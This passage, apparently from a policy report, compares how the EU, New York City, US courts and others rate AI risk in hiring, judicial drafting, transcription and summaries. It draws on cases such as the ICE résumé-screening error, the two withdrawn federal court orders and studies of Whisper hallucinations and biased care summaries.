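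The experimental evidence favours the EU's choice, which doesn't require anyone to guess how attentive a recruiter will be. The drawback is that an employer whose recruiters read every application has the same duties as one whose recruiters read none.

### New York City's threshold

New York City's rule for private employers also depends on how much a tool's output influences the decision. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools used in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

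The audits centre on the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

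New York City's Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules limit that to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in other ways, including by a person.

The law's test is narrower than the federal one, because a decision can have several principal bases but only one criterion can weigh more than any other. If an employer gives 40% of the weight to an AI score and 20% each to an interview, a test and a reference, the law applies. If each counts for 25%, the law does not apply, even though the AI score may still decide who is hired. Employers set the weights themselves and usually don't publish them.

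*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested the law by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, a situation they call "null compliance". An employer that posts nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't substantially assist anyone, or may be ignoring its duties.

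Nearly all of the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The researchers suggest that the employers' discretion may explain this too, since an employer with an embarrassing result could decide that its tool is out of scope and not publish the audit. The published results may therefore be more favorable than the unpublished ones.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. This is probably weak evidence of compliance, because applicants rarely know that a tool scored them. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and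 found at least 17 potential cases.

The difference between one and 17 matters more than the low number of complaints, because both counts cover the same companies. When a regulator did look, much of what it found depended on how hard it questioned the employer's account. Federal agencies that rate their hiring software under the OPM memo have no outside regulator to question their ratings.

### The recruits sent on the wrong course

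A résumé tool can also do serious harm without rejecting anyone. In January 2026, NBC News reported, citing two unnamed law enforcement officials, that an AI error had sent many new ICE recruits into field offices without proper training. ICE was rushing to add 10,000 officers and had used the tool in autumn 2025 to find applicants who already had police experience.

The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* reports, citing NBC's sources, that recruits with police experience took a four-week online course and everyone else was supposed to take an eight-week course in person at a federal academy in Georgia. The tool put people in the online group if the word "officer" appeared on their résumé, including some who had been another kind of officer and some who had only written that they hoped to become an ICE officer. Police1, a news site for police,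 also reports that keywords such as "officer" triggered the error. Most of the new applicants were flagged as experienced, although many had never worked for a police force.

The officials said ICE immediately began correcting the mistake by checking résumés by hand and bringing people back to the academy. They did not know how many recruits had been affected or how many had already started making arrests. They also said field offices give new officers further training before sending them out, and that the affected recruits had probably received it.

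ICE has not published its own account. The public inventory listed an ICE résumé-screening tool, which DHS retired in its July 2026 revision. It is unclear whether this was the tool in NBC's story, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1343* lists that tool and its developer as unknown. If the tool in the story only searched for a word, it may not have been AI under the EU Act's definition, because it inferred nothing.

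Hiring rules exist mainly to protect applicants from unfair rejection, but nobody lost a job through this error. The misclassified recruits got a shorter training course, and the people most at risk were those the undertrained officers might stop, search or arrest. The AI Incident Database lists both the recruits and members of the public subject to enforcement among those harmed, although no published case links a particular injury or wrongful arrest to the error.

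The number of people affected can therefore be much larger than the number of applicants. If the tool had misrouted 200 recruits and each had arrested 50 people, officers without the intended training would have arrested 10,000 people, but a count of applicants would include only the 200 recruits. These figures are invented because nobody has published the real ones.

Sorting applicants by previous job also sounds harmless enough to get a low rating. The European Commission says that software that classifies applicants' degrees into standard categories, without judging them, may count as preparatory and so qualify for the filter. A supplier could plausibly say the same of a tool that marks each applicant as "police experience" or "no police experience". The argument should fail if the employer also uses the label to decide who receives in-person firearms and arrest training, but the supplier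 may not know about that use.

OPM's conditions, which came roughly ten months after the error, would have partly helped. An official who read the whole application would have noticed that a compliance officer is not a police officer. But OPM asks agencies to pay particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant, and this error gave applicants credit for experience they lacked. An agency could therefore sample its rejections carefully and never find the error.

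The online course turned out to be weaker than four weeks of training. On 2 December 2026, the DHS inspector general reported on how ICE had cut its courses. According to MPR News' *Trump’s ICE hiring surge came with steep cuts to officer training* (2026), experienced recruits had previously taken a 29-day course in person. The online replacement let them retake exams repeatedly, and the vast majority finished in under ten days. Five finished in under two hours, and one recruit passed on the 32nd attempt.

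As MPR News describes them, the inspector general's findings concern the courses, not the tool that assigned recruits to them. They still make the tool's error look worse, because a recruit with no police background could have gone into the field after a few days of online training. By mid-2026, 3,516 officers had graduated from the online course, according to YAC News' *ICE cut deportation officer training by up to 45 per cent* (2026). Many had police experience, and the total doesn't show how many were assigned to the course by mistake.

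ICE accepted the inspector general's recommendations. In December 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that about 60% of the officers trained under the shorter standards had been retrained and that the rest were working alongside experienced colleagues.

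## Court policies and the orders that had to be withdrawn

OPM's hiring memo and the EU Act differ on whether a human reviewer should affect an AI system's risk tier. Most court policies assume there will be a reviewer and specify how closely that person must check the AI's output. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew error-filled orders after staff used chatbots on early drafts that never went through the usual checks.

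### Four tiers for state courts

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that supports US state courts, sorts AI uses into four tiers. It runs the scheme with the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells legal research software. Their joint body, the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, explained the tiers in *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (February 2025).

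| Tier | Examples | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | AI in word processors; summarising meetings; first drafts of emails; retrieving data from routine filings | A human on the loop, who supervises the output |
| Moderate | Drafting an opinion; research on a reliable platform | A human in the loop, who verifies citations, accuracy and quality |
| High | Predicting risk or reoffending for pre-trial release, sentencing or other legal decisions | A human in the loop, who reviews and revises the output and makes the decision |
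| Unacceptable | Automating decisions about life and death, family relations, incarceration, health or housing | None, because courts should not use AI for this |

Each court decides whether to follow the guide. The consortium also suggests that a court ask who would be harmed if a tool failed and how serious the harm would be. Those questions cover two of the four terms in the stakes formula, but the answers don't determine the tier. Staff can also fill in a checklist, but it scores their habits, such as whether they verify citations, rather than the AI use.

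The moderate rating for opinions doesn't fit the consortium's definition of high risk, which covers uses that "may impact a person's rights", because judicial opinions decide people's rights. The consortium may have reasoned that a judge can check a draft against the record line by line, whereas a prediction that a defendant will reoffend is a number that is much harder to check. If so, the moderate rating is right only when someone checks the draft.

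### Drafting moves up a tier

The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts raised the rating in August 2025. Its *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) rates drafting a substantive brief or opinion as high-risk, and drafting routine orders and notices as between moderate and high. The two flawed orders date from the weeks just before, but the consortium doesn't mention them. Its only explanation for the change is a general remark that the perceived risk of a task may change as technology develops.

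NCSC's web page *Principles & practices for AI use in courts*, an undated summary of the February guide, still lists drafting opinions as moderate risk. A clerk who reads it will therefore put the task in a different tier from a clerk who reads the August guide.

The move changes very little for the person checking the draft. Both tiers require a human in the loop, which the August guide defines in the same words for both as someone who actively engages with the output and revises it if necessary before anyone uses it. Both also require testing against questions that lawyers have vetted.

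The software requirements are stricter in the high tier. A tool for drafting opinions must be trained in the main areas of law, the jurisdiction's statutes and local court practice, with the sources documented. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot would struggle to show that it meets these requirements.

The August guide also widened the top tier, which now includes judging whether a witness is credible. It covers cases in which even a first draft by AI could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". But the high-risk tier lets courts use AI to draft opinions, which is hard to reconcile with that rule because any first draft influences the person who edits it. In the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people followed a biased recommendation even in some conditions where they thought it was poor. The consortium doesn't explain how a judge would notice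 a subconscious influence, so whether a draft is permitted depends on something the judge can't observe.

### What counts as assisting a judge in the EU

Point 8(a) of the EU Act's Annex III covers AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Any one of these uses is enough for a system to be covered, as are similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of uses that are covered and uses that are not. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day predicts that national authorities will use the Commission's guidance on classification as a benchmark.

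| Task | Classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment, or its reasoning, from the facts and the law | High-risk | Nothing listed; drafts in small claims count too |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case | High-risk | Searching only by keyword or area of law |
| Sorting new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Listed but exempt | Recommending whether a claim is admissible |
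| Proofreading a judgment | Listed at most, and exempt | Changing the content |
| Comparing a finished draft with the file and pointing out factual questions it missed | Listed but exempt | Suggesting how to answer them |
| Assigning cases to judges by specialisation, workload and holidays | Not listed | Assessing legal questions, such as whether the court has jurisdiction |
| Building a chronology of events from the evidence | Not listed | Evaluating the evidence or drawing conclusions from it |
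| Answering questions about procedure on a court's website | Not listed | Nothing listed |

In February 2025 the consortium rated opinion-drafting moderate risk, while the Commission rates it high-risk and allows no exemption because a draft is so close to the decision. Since August 2025 both have rated it high-risk, but the EU puts most of the duties on the company that supplies the drafting software, while the consortium puts them on the court.

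The Commission's test for drafting is easy to apply, since a system either writes the reasoning or doesn't, but its test for finding precedents is harder. Software that analyses the facts of a case and suggests which decisions apply is high-risk. A public database of case law is exempt, even if it summarises decisions and accepts questions in ordinary language. But a clerk can type the facts of a case into the database and get much the same help. The database still keeps its exemption because its provider intended it as a search engine.

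The chronology example is more doubtful. The Commission thinks software that builds a timeline from many documents only organises the evidence. But if two witnesses give different times for the same event, the software has to show one, show both or leave the event out, which may affect what the judge thinks happened. Because the Commission treats the tool as outside the list, and not merely exempt, its provider doesn't have to register it or document why it is harmless. Software that fills in an order for an undisputed debt is high-risk, yet the timeline tool could do more harm in one murder trial than the other could in a great many debt cases.

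Case assignment could also affect the outcome of a case, because judges differ in how they decide. The Commission's example is safer than the label suggests, since the software uses only specialisation, workload and holidays.

The American list is stricter on court chatbots. The consortium rates tools that deal directly with the public as moderate to high risk, partly because of concerns about misinformation and access to justice. The Commission leaves website chatbots off its list because they don't assist a judge. That follows from the wording of point 8(a), but a person without a lawyer can lose a case before a judge reads it if a chatbot gives them the wrong deadline.

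The Commission's rule on linked parts also applies to courts. One of its examples is a system that groups repetitive cases by their facts, finds the reasoning in earlier decisions and proposes text for new ones. The grouping step could be exempt if a court used it alone, but the three steps together influence the outcome, so the whole system is high-risk.

### Lists of groups, tools and permitted tasks

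European courts had a graded list of AI uses well before chatbots became common. In December 2018 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, which is part of the Council of Europe and not the EU, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. The charter sorted uses into four groups: uses to encourage, such as better search of case law; uses that need considerable precautions; uses that need more research first, such as profiling judges; and uses to treat with the most extreme reservations, such as profiling individuals in criminal cases. The commission grouped uses by how much confidence it had in them, but it did not attach a specific human check to each level.

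Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises most of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution bans some uses of AI and lists others as high-risk or low-risk. Reaching conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts is listed as high-risk. Producing supporting text for a judge's decision is listed as low-risk, provided that the judge supervises the work and is responsible for the final version.

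The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) includes an interim policy that took effect that October and covers all the state's judges and court employees. They may use generative AI products only if the courts' technology division has approved them, and only after a training course. The October 2025 list of approved products included Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a translation tool and the free version of ChatGPT. Users must review everything the software produces.

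The approach works best for protecting confidentiality. A tool that the courts host themselves can handle sensitive material, unlike a public chatbot. Staff may not upload any filed document to a public tool, even if the document is already public. The court system explains that a judge might later seal the record, and nobody could then remove the document from the chatbot.

Rule 8 of the policy warns that approval means a product is technically safe, not that it is suitable for a particular task, and lets judges and supervisors forbid particular uses. The policy also warns that general-purpose AI is not suitable for legal writing or legal research, but this warning is in the explanatory part, not in the section of mandatory requirements. A New York intern who researched an opinion with the free version of ChatGPT would be using an approved product for a purpose that the policy advises against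 but doesn't expressly ban. The mandatory rule that applies is the duty to review the output.

Other American policies name permitted tasks. Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) lets judges use AI to draft routine administrative orders, to search and summarise depositions and briefs, and to do legal research if the tool was trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal sources. LawNext's *ABA Working Group Publishes Guidelines for Responsible AI Use* (2025) describes what appears to be the source of this list, a set of guidelines that five judges and a professor of law and computer science wrote for judges and others in state and federal courts.

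A list of permitted tasks is easy for a busy clerk to follow, though deciding whether a task is "routine" takes some judgement. An order granting an extra week to file a document is routine unless missing the original deadline would have ended the case.

According to the California Courts presentation *AI Task Force Workstreams* (April 2025), the state's model policy covers court staff for any use of generative AI, but covers judges only for tasks outside their role in deciding cases. The policy therefore applies to a clerk who drafts an opinion with AI but not to a judge who does the same. Courts may also ban generative AI entirely.

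### An intern, a clerk and two unchecked drafts

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal district court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers wrote to him on 22 July to point out a series of errors in his opinion. They identified three earlier cases whose outcomes or holdings it had misstated, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew the opinion. In a letter to Neals, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, singled out two quotations that the opinion had attributed to the defendants.

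Neals (2025) explained in a letter for the Senate that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the case without telling anyone. Both the law school and his chambers (his office and staff) prohibited this use of ChatGPT. The chambers rule covered research and drafting, but Neals had only communicated it verbally.

The second order came from Judge Henry Wingate of the federal district court in southern Mississippi. Teachers, students and others had sued over House Bill 1193, a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July 2025, Wingate issued a temporary order blocking the law. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists its errors. The order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case, including a university's Black Student Union and the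 state library association. It quoted four phrases, such as "institutional bias", that do not appear in the law. It also relied on sworn statements by four people who do not appear in the record.

According to Wingate (2025), a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search and chat tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information from the case file. The clerk entered no confidential material. Much of the advice to courts, including New York's, concentrates on preventing leaks, but a clerk can follow every confidentiality rule and still produce an order with invented plaintiffs.

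Both judges said their chambers normally put every draft opinion through several levels of review, including citation-checking software. They said an early draft in each case reached the public docket (the official record of the case) without that review. Neither judge's letter explains who posted the draft, why nothing stopped it, or whether the judge had read it.

Neals said he had since put his ban in writing and strengthened the review of opinions. Wingate said he now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must print every cited case from a legal database and attach it to the final draft.

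The direct harm to the parties in the New Jersey case seems to have been small. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again denied the company's motion to dismiss. The company had to pay lawyers to find the mistakes and wait about two months for a reliable ruling.

### The corrected order was wrong too

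The consequences lasted much longer in Mississippi. The state's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July 2025, and the court replaced the order the next day. Robinson (2026) writes in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the corrected version was backdated to 20 July and that Judge Wingate refused to put the original back on the docket, calling its inaccuracies "clerical". He later told the Senate that he had removed the original so that nobody would rely on it, and that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information, not a mistake in the legal reasoning.

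The corrected order cited a case called *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation in July 2025, Robinson reports, but it was still in the order when the appeals court heard arguments more than a year later.

In October 2025 Wingate had told the Senate that the root cause was "a lapse in human oversight", because staff had posted a draft that skipped the final review. That doesn't account for the error in the corrected order, which his chambers issued after the state had warned them that the first version contained fabrications. They had every reason to look up each citation. Either nobody reviewed the replacement properly, or a reviewer failed to notice that one of the cited cases doesn't exist. Wingate's new rule about printing cited cases would have caught the error if anyone had applied it to the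 order already on the docket.

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the region's appeals court, threw out the preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting block on the law that Wingate had issued later, and gave the case to a different judge. News From The States reports that the court had told the lawyers in August to prepare to argue about such a transfer. Judge Jerry Smith wrote of "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications" and, according to Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'*, of "extraordinarily grave errors". Arrington notes that judges rarely use the power to reassign a case.

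The AI errors may not have been the only reason the teachers lost their injunction, since Smith also criticised how Wingate had read Supreme Court precedent. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which contains the outcome, so just two of the three judges endorsed the criticism. The panel imposed no sanctions and didn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

Still, the consequences now fall on people other than the chambers staff. The state can enforce House Bill 1193 while the case continues. The teachers and students, who wrote none of the fabricated material, have to begin again before a new judge. For a few days, the state was subject to an order based partly on statements attributed to people who may not exist.

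The Fifth Circuit could examine the original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and Smith called the court "lucky" to have it.

### What the federal judiciary advises

The Administrative Office of the US Courts sent interim guidance to all federal judges and staff on 31 July 2025, 11 days after Wingate's first order. By then, both judges had withdrawn their orders. The office told senators that the guidance consisted of "general, non-technical suggestions" that would serve until the judiciary developed permanent policy (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025).

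The guidance has no risk tiers. It warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends "extreme caution" when AI helps with novel legal questions. It says users remain accountable for their work, should independently verify everything AI produces, and should consider whether to disclose their use of AI. It also suggests that courts consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools. That would combine New York's list of products with Texas's list of tasks, but each court has to write its own.

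In a Senate speech, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley urged every judge to adopt formal rules rather than suggestions and said that Congress would step in if the judiciary didn't fix the problem. He praised a New York federal judge who had begun requiring lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they had checked their filings. That rule applies to what lawyers submit, but both of the flawed orders came from judges' own staff.

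More importantly, he pointed out that both sets of errors came to light because the parties had good lawyers with time to check every quotation. He feared that a defendant without a lawyer might never have discovered them. In the stakes formula, the share of errors that go uncaught depends partly on whom the order affects, and it is probably highest for the people least able to appeal. The two withdrawn orders are therefore little evidence of how many flawed ones are still in force.

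The Administrative Office also told senators that it doesn't systematically track nationwide how judges respond to suspected AI errors in lawyers' filings, and its letter gives no count of AI errors in judges' own orders.

### Whether the tier failed or the check did

Neither judge mentions a risk tier in his letter. Neals had banned AI for research and drafting, which is stricter than the consortium's high tier and amounts to treating those uses as unacceptable. The intern ignored the ban, so a higher tier would have changed nothing in Neals's chambers. Wingate's letter doesn't mention any AI rule that applied to the clerk, although his normal review should have caught the errors whatever their source.

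According to the letters, the first failure was that a draft went out before anyone had reviewed it. This is a simpler problem than the one in the hiring experiments, which found that reviewers defer to software. Those experiments suggest that judges and clerks may approve bad drafts even after reading them. A policy that requires human review has to deal with both problems, and training people to be more sceptical only helps with the second.

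Suppose a court's staff produce 1,000 drafts a year with AI, 100 of them contain an invented citation, and one draft in ten reaches the docket without review. Ten flawed drafts would then be docketed unreviewed, and if reviewers miss a tenth of the other 90, nine more would get through. Perfect reviewers would catch those nine but not the first ten. To stop those ten, the court needs a safeguard that doesn't rely on staff remembering to get a review, such as a docketing system that won't accept an opinion until a second person has signed for it.

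The tier still matters because AI changes the consequences of an old mistake. Clerks must sometimes have posted the wrong file before chatbots existed. An early human draft might have had gaps, typing errors and a weak argument, but it would be very unlikely to have 11 invented plaintiffs. The February rating looked reasonable only if the review always happened. Skipping the review is now more dangerous, which supports the consortium's decision to raise opinion-drafting to the high tier.

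The EU's high-risk rating for drafting software might not have helped either if these had been European courts. The rating depends on intended purpose, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity is sold as a tool for writing judgments. A court that set up a general chatbot to draft decisions could take on the provider's duties, but it is much less clear that one intern opening a website would have the same effect. The rating would apply to the drafting products that courts buy openly, which already have a supplier, a contract and probably some testing.

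The software requirements might be the most useful part of the August guide. If a chambers allowed only research tools that link to real cases, fabricated citations would be rarer and easier to spot. But the consortium warns that even well-trained legal tools still invent things. Staff could also get around a software rule, as they could a ban, by using a chatbot on their own phones.

Neals's ban has also drawn criticism. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors saw more to gain from embracing AI. Total bans are hard to define now that ordinary research services contain AI. Neals concedes this in a footnote that distinguishes generating text from using research tools whose AI features nobody can avoid, and his own chambers check citations with software that uses AI.

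A stronger argument against the ban is that it gives staff who use AI anyway a reason to hide it, as the intern did. Reviewers who don't know that someone used a chatbot on a draft have less reason to suspect that a quotation is invented. If Neals allowed some uses and required staff to disclose them, his reviewers would know which drafts needed the most care.

Wingate's rule about printing cited cases applies to every opinion, so it doesn't depend on anyone admitting to using AI. It catches invented cases because there is nothing to print. Following it takes little effort, and a second clerk can quickly check that it was done. But it would not have caught the invented plaintiffs, the false quotations from House Bill 1193 or the four missing witnesses. To catch those, someone has to compare the draft with the complaint, the statute and the evidence in the file.

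## Transcription and summaries: tasks usually rated low

In the New Jersey and Mississippi cases, staff used AI to research or draft a decision. Many offices use it a step earlier, to transcribe what people said or summarize a long file. Lists usually rate this work low-risk because a person reads the result and then decides. That rating is reasonable if the reader would notice a bad transcript or a lopsided summary, but several recent studies give reasons to doubt that they would.

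### The court transcript

The European Commission's draft guidance leaves court speech-to-text off the high-risk list. In its example, software turns recordings of hearings into text, separates the speakers, adds punctuation and corrects legal terms and names. The transcript goes into the case file. The Commission accepts that inaccuracies "may affect fundamental rights" but still considers the software out of scope.

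Its reasoning follows from the wording of point 8(a) and the intended-purpose test. Software that writes down a witness's words doesn't help a judge interpret the facts or apply the law, even if the judge later relies on the transcript and however much damage an error could do. A court may also use AI to find when a topic came up in the transcript. The classification could change if the software also summarises the transcript, picks out the key arguments or makes recommendations to the judge.

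This makes some sense, because anyone with the recording can check a transcript word by word, whereas a summary depends on a judgement about what matters. But the example includes tasks that aren't purely mechanical. If the software attributes a prosecutor's suggestion to the defendant, the file contains an admission that nobody made. If it "corrects" an unusual name to a more familiar one, the file may put the wrong person at the scene. Because the tool isn't on the list, the high-risk rules don't require its supplier to find out how often these errors happen.

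The example could still change before the guidelines are final. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Sentences nobody spoke

Speech recognition systems can add whole sentences as well as get words wrong. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips of recorded interviews through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, in spring 2023. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the clips twice, looked for text that differed between runs and checked suspicious cases by hand.

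Researchers found that Whisper invented phrases or sentences in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The rest of each transcript was often highly accurate. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". The researchers classed 38% of the inventions as harmful because they described violence, made up a relationship or an illness, or implied a false authority. This is a broad count, since the false authority group includes transcripts that end with "Thank you for watching!"

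A rate of 1.4% sounds low because the clips averaged only ten seconds. Across nearly 40 hours of audio, Whisper invented something about five times per hour, and the researchers judged about two of those inventions harmful. The true number may have been higher because the method could not detect an invention that was the same in both runs. But more than half of the audio came from people with aphasia, so an ordinary meeting would probably have had fewer.

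Invented text was more common when speakers paused longer, as people with aphasia often do. A frightened witness or someone waiting for an interpreter may also pause a lot, though Koenecke and colleagues did not test either. They also cite earlier research that found speech recognition less accurate for speakers of African American English and for people with voice disorders. An average error rate can therefore be low even when most of the errors affect a few groups.

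These figures describe software from 2023. Researchers have since used a harsher test, playing the software audio that contains no speech, so the only correct transcript is a blank one. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), a later version of Whisper, large-v3, wrote something for 40.3% of such clips in a 2025 test. Aparin, Popov and colleagues found a rate of 87% for the same version on their own set of clips, and cut it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer systems from other developers. Four of them wrote text for 25% to 36% of the clips, while the researchers' own system did so for 4.5%.

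These results are relevant to the gaps in a hearing, when people shuffle papers or wait for a document, not to the speech that makes up most of it. Software that cuts out silence before transcribing should avoid some of the invented text. Still, the best and worst results differ by a factor of about 20 between systems that are all called "speech-to-text", so a court that knows only the label can't tell whether it has bought one of the better or worse ones. It may not know whether Whisper is involved either, because, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), developers have trained other systems on Whisper's output, which can pass on its faults.

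### Summaries that leave things out

Failures in summaries are harder to see. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used 617 real descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers in a London borough. Rickman made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four language models then summarised both versions at six different lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

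Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women, but those by Google's Gemma did. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. It wrote that one man had had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall, but replaced these with "health complications" when summarising the identical record about a woman. It described another man as having a "complex medical history" and the woman in the matching record as a 78-year-old living alone in a town house.

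Rickman also checked for invented diagnoses and found 18 across all four models' summaries. Gemma's bias therefore came mostly from leaving things out or making them vague. A social worker who checked each line of the woman's summary against her record could find every statement true and still not notice the missing diagnosis.

Both newer models date from 2024 and much better ones exist now, so the study is weak evidence about what a council's software does today. The descriptions were also at most 500 words long, whereas real care files can span decades. The contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma is still relevant, because they came out in the same year and did the same task on the same records, but only one treated women differently.

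Rickman did not test whether anyone received less care. He argues that because councils allocate care by need, a woman could receive less if a summary understates her needs. He also considers it optimistic to expect a face-to-face assessment to correct the first impression completely.

### Whether readers' decisions move

Other researchers have tested the step that Rickman left open, though with shoppers and web users instead of social workers. The largest effect comes from a study at the University of California San Diego. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measures how often summaries change the tone of a text. A language model labels the original and the summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers count the mismatches. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in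 LLM-Generated Content*, reports a rate of about 26%, averaged over the models tested.

The team then had 70 people read either a product review or an AI summary of it. Those who read the summary said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. But MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers had picked summaries that drastically changed the tone, so a typical summary would have a much smaller effect than this 32-point gap.

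Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran a larger and more realistic test. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on four disputed health topics, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes towards their own slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly enough to take an average reader from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. The summaries that stressed benefits had effects on those two outcomes that were too small to distinguish from chance.

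The most useful experiment for an office that keeps the original file is in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 278 people descriptions of four Amazon products, such as a camera and a dog leash, then showed them an AI summary of the customer reviews and some of the reviews, in varying order. Whichever people read first anchored their opinions. Reading the reviews second could still shift an opinion formed from the summary, but reading the summary second could not shift one formed from the reviews. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

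This partly supports the Commission's position that AI may summarise medical reports for a benefits official if the official also reads the relevant parts. Reading the source corrects a summary to some extent. It would probably work better if the official read the source first, but then the summary would save very little time.

None of these experiments involved professionals deciding real cases. A social worker knows more about care than a shopper knows about dog leashes, has more at stake and may have met the person whose case it is. The effects on professional decisions could be much smaller, but it would be rash to assume they are zero, given how readily Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed good software.

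### Social work records

Social work shows how these errors can matter. Joung, Nam and colleagues point out in *Making Visible, Making Invisible* that social work records determine who is eligible for support and whose needs the welfare system recognises.

British councils have adopted AI note-taking quickly. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by a Christian charity, cites research that found the tools in use at 85 local authorities. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes how the tools record an assessment meeting, transcribe it and summarise it into a standard template. Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* suggests that "transcription" may be the wrong word for such products, because many also write reports or support decisions. If a court bought a tool that did all this, the Commission's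 example would no longer cover it.

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, published a study of how social workers use the tools. It interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that gives legal advice on adult social care. Many were enthusiastic, saying the tools saved time on paperwork, improved their work-life balance and let them concentrate on the person in front of them.

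They also described errors, the worst of which were false warnings of suicidal thoughts that had reached official records (CARE reports). A false warning could lead to an unnecessary mental health intervention, or count against a parent when a council decides whether a child is safe at home. It also stays on file, where the next social worker will see it in the same confident prose as everything else, with no sign that software wrote it.

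Social workers took full responsibility for what AI transcription tools produced, but they disagreed about when it was appropriate to use them, and their views of what a "human in the loop" should do varied "significantly", according to findings quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that practitioners could face professional or legal consequences for errors in AI-written notes. The institute described the councils' evaluation as "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

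A study of 39 people can show that an error happens but not how often. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for these tools in social work, or a case in which a false note demonstrably changed a decision. That is not very reassuring, because a council could find such a case only by comparing notes with recordings.

### The case for a low rating

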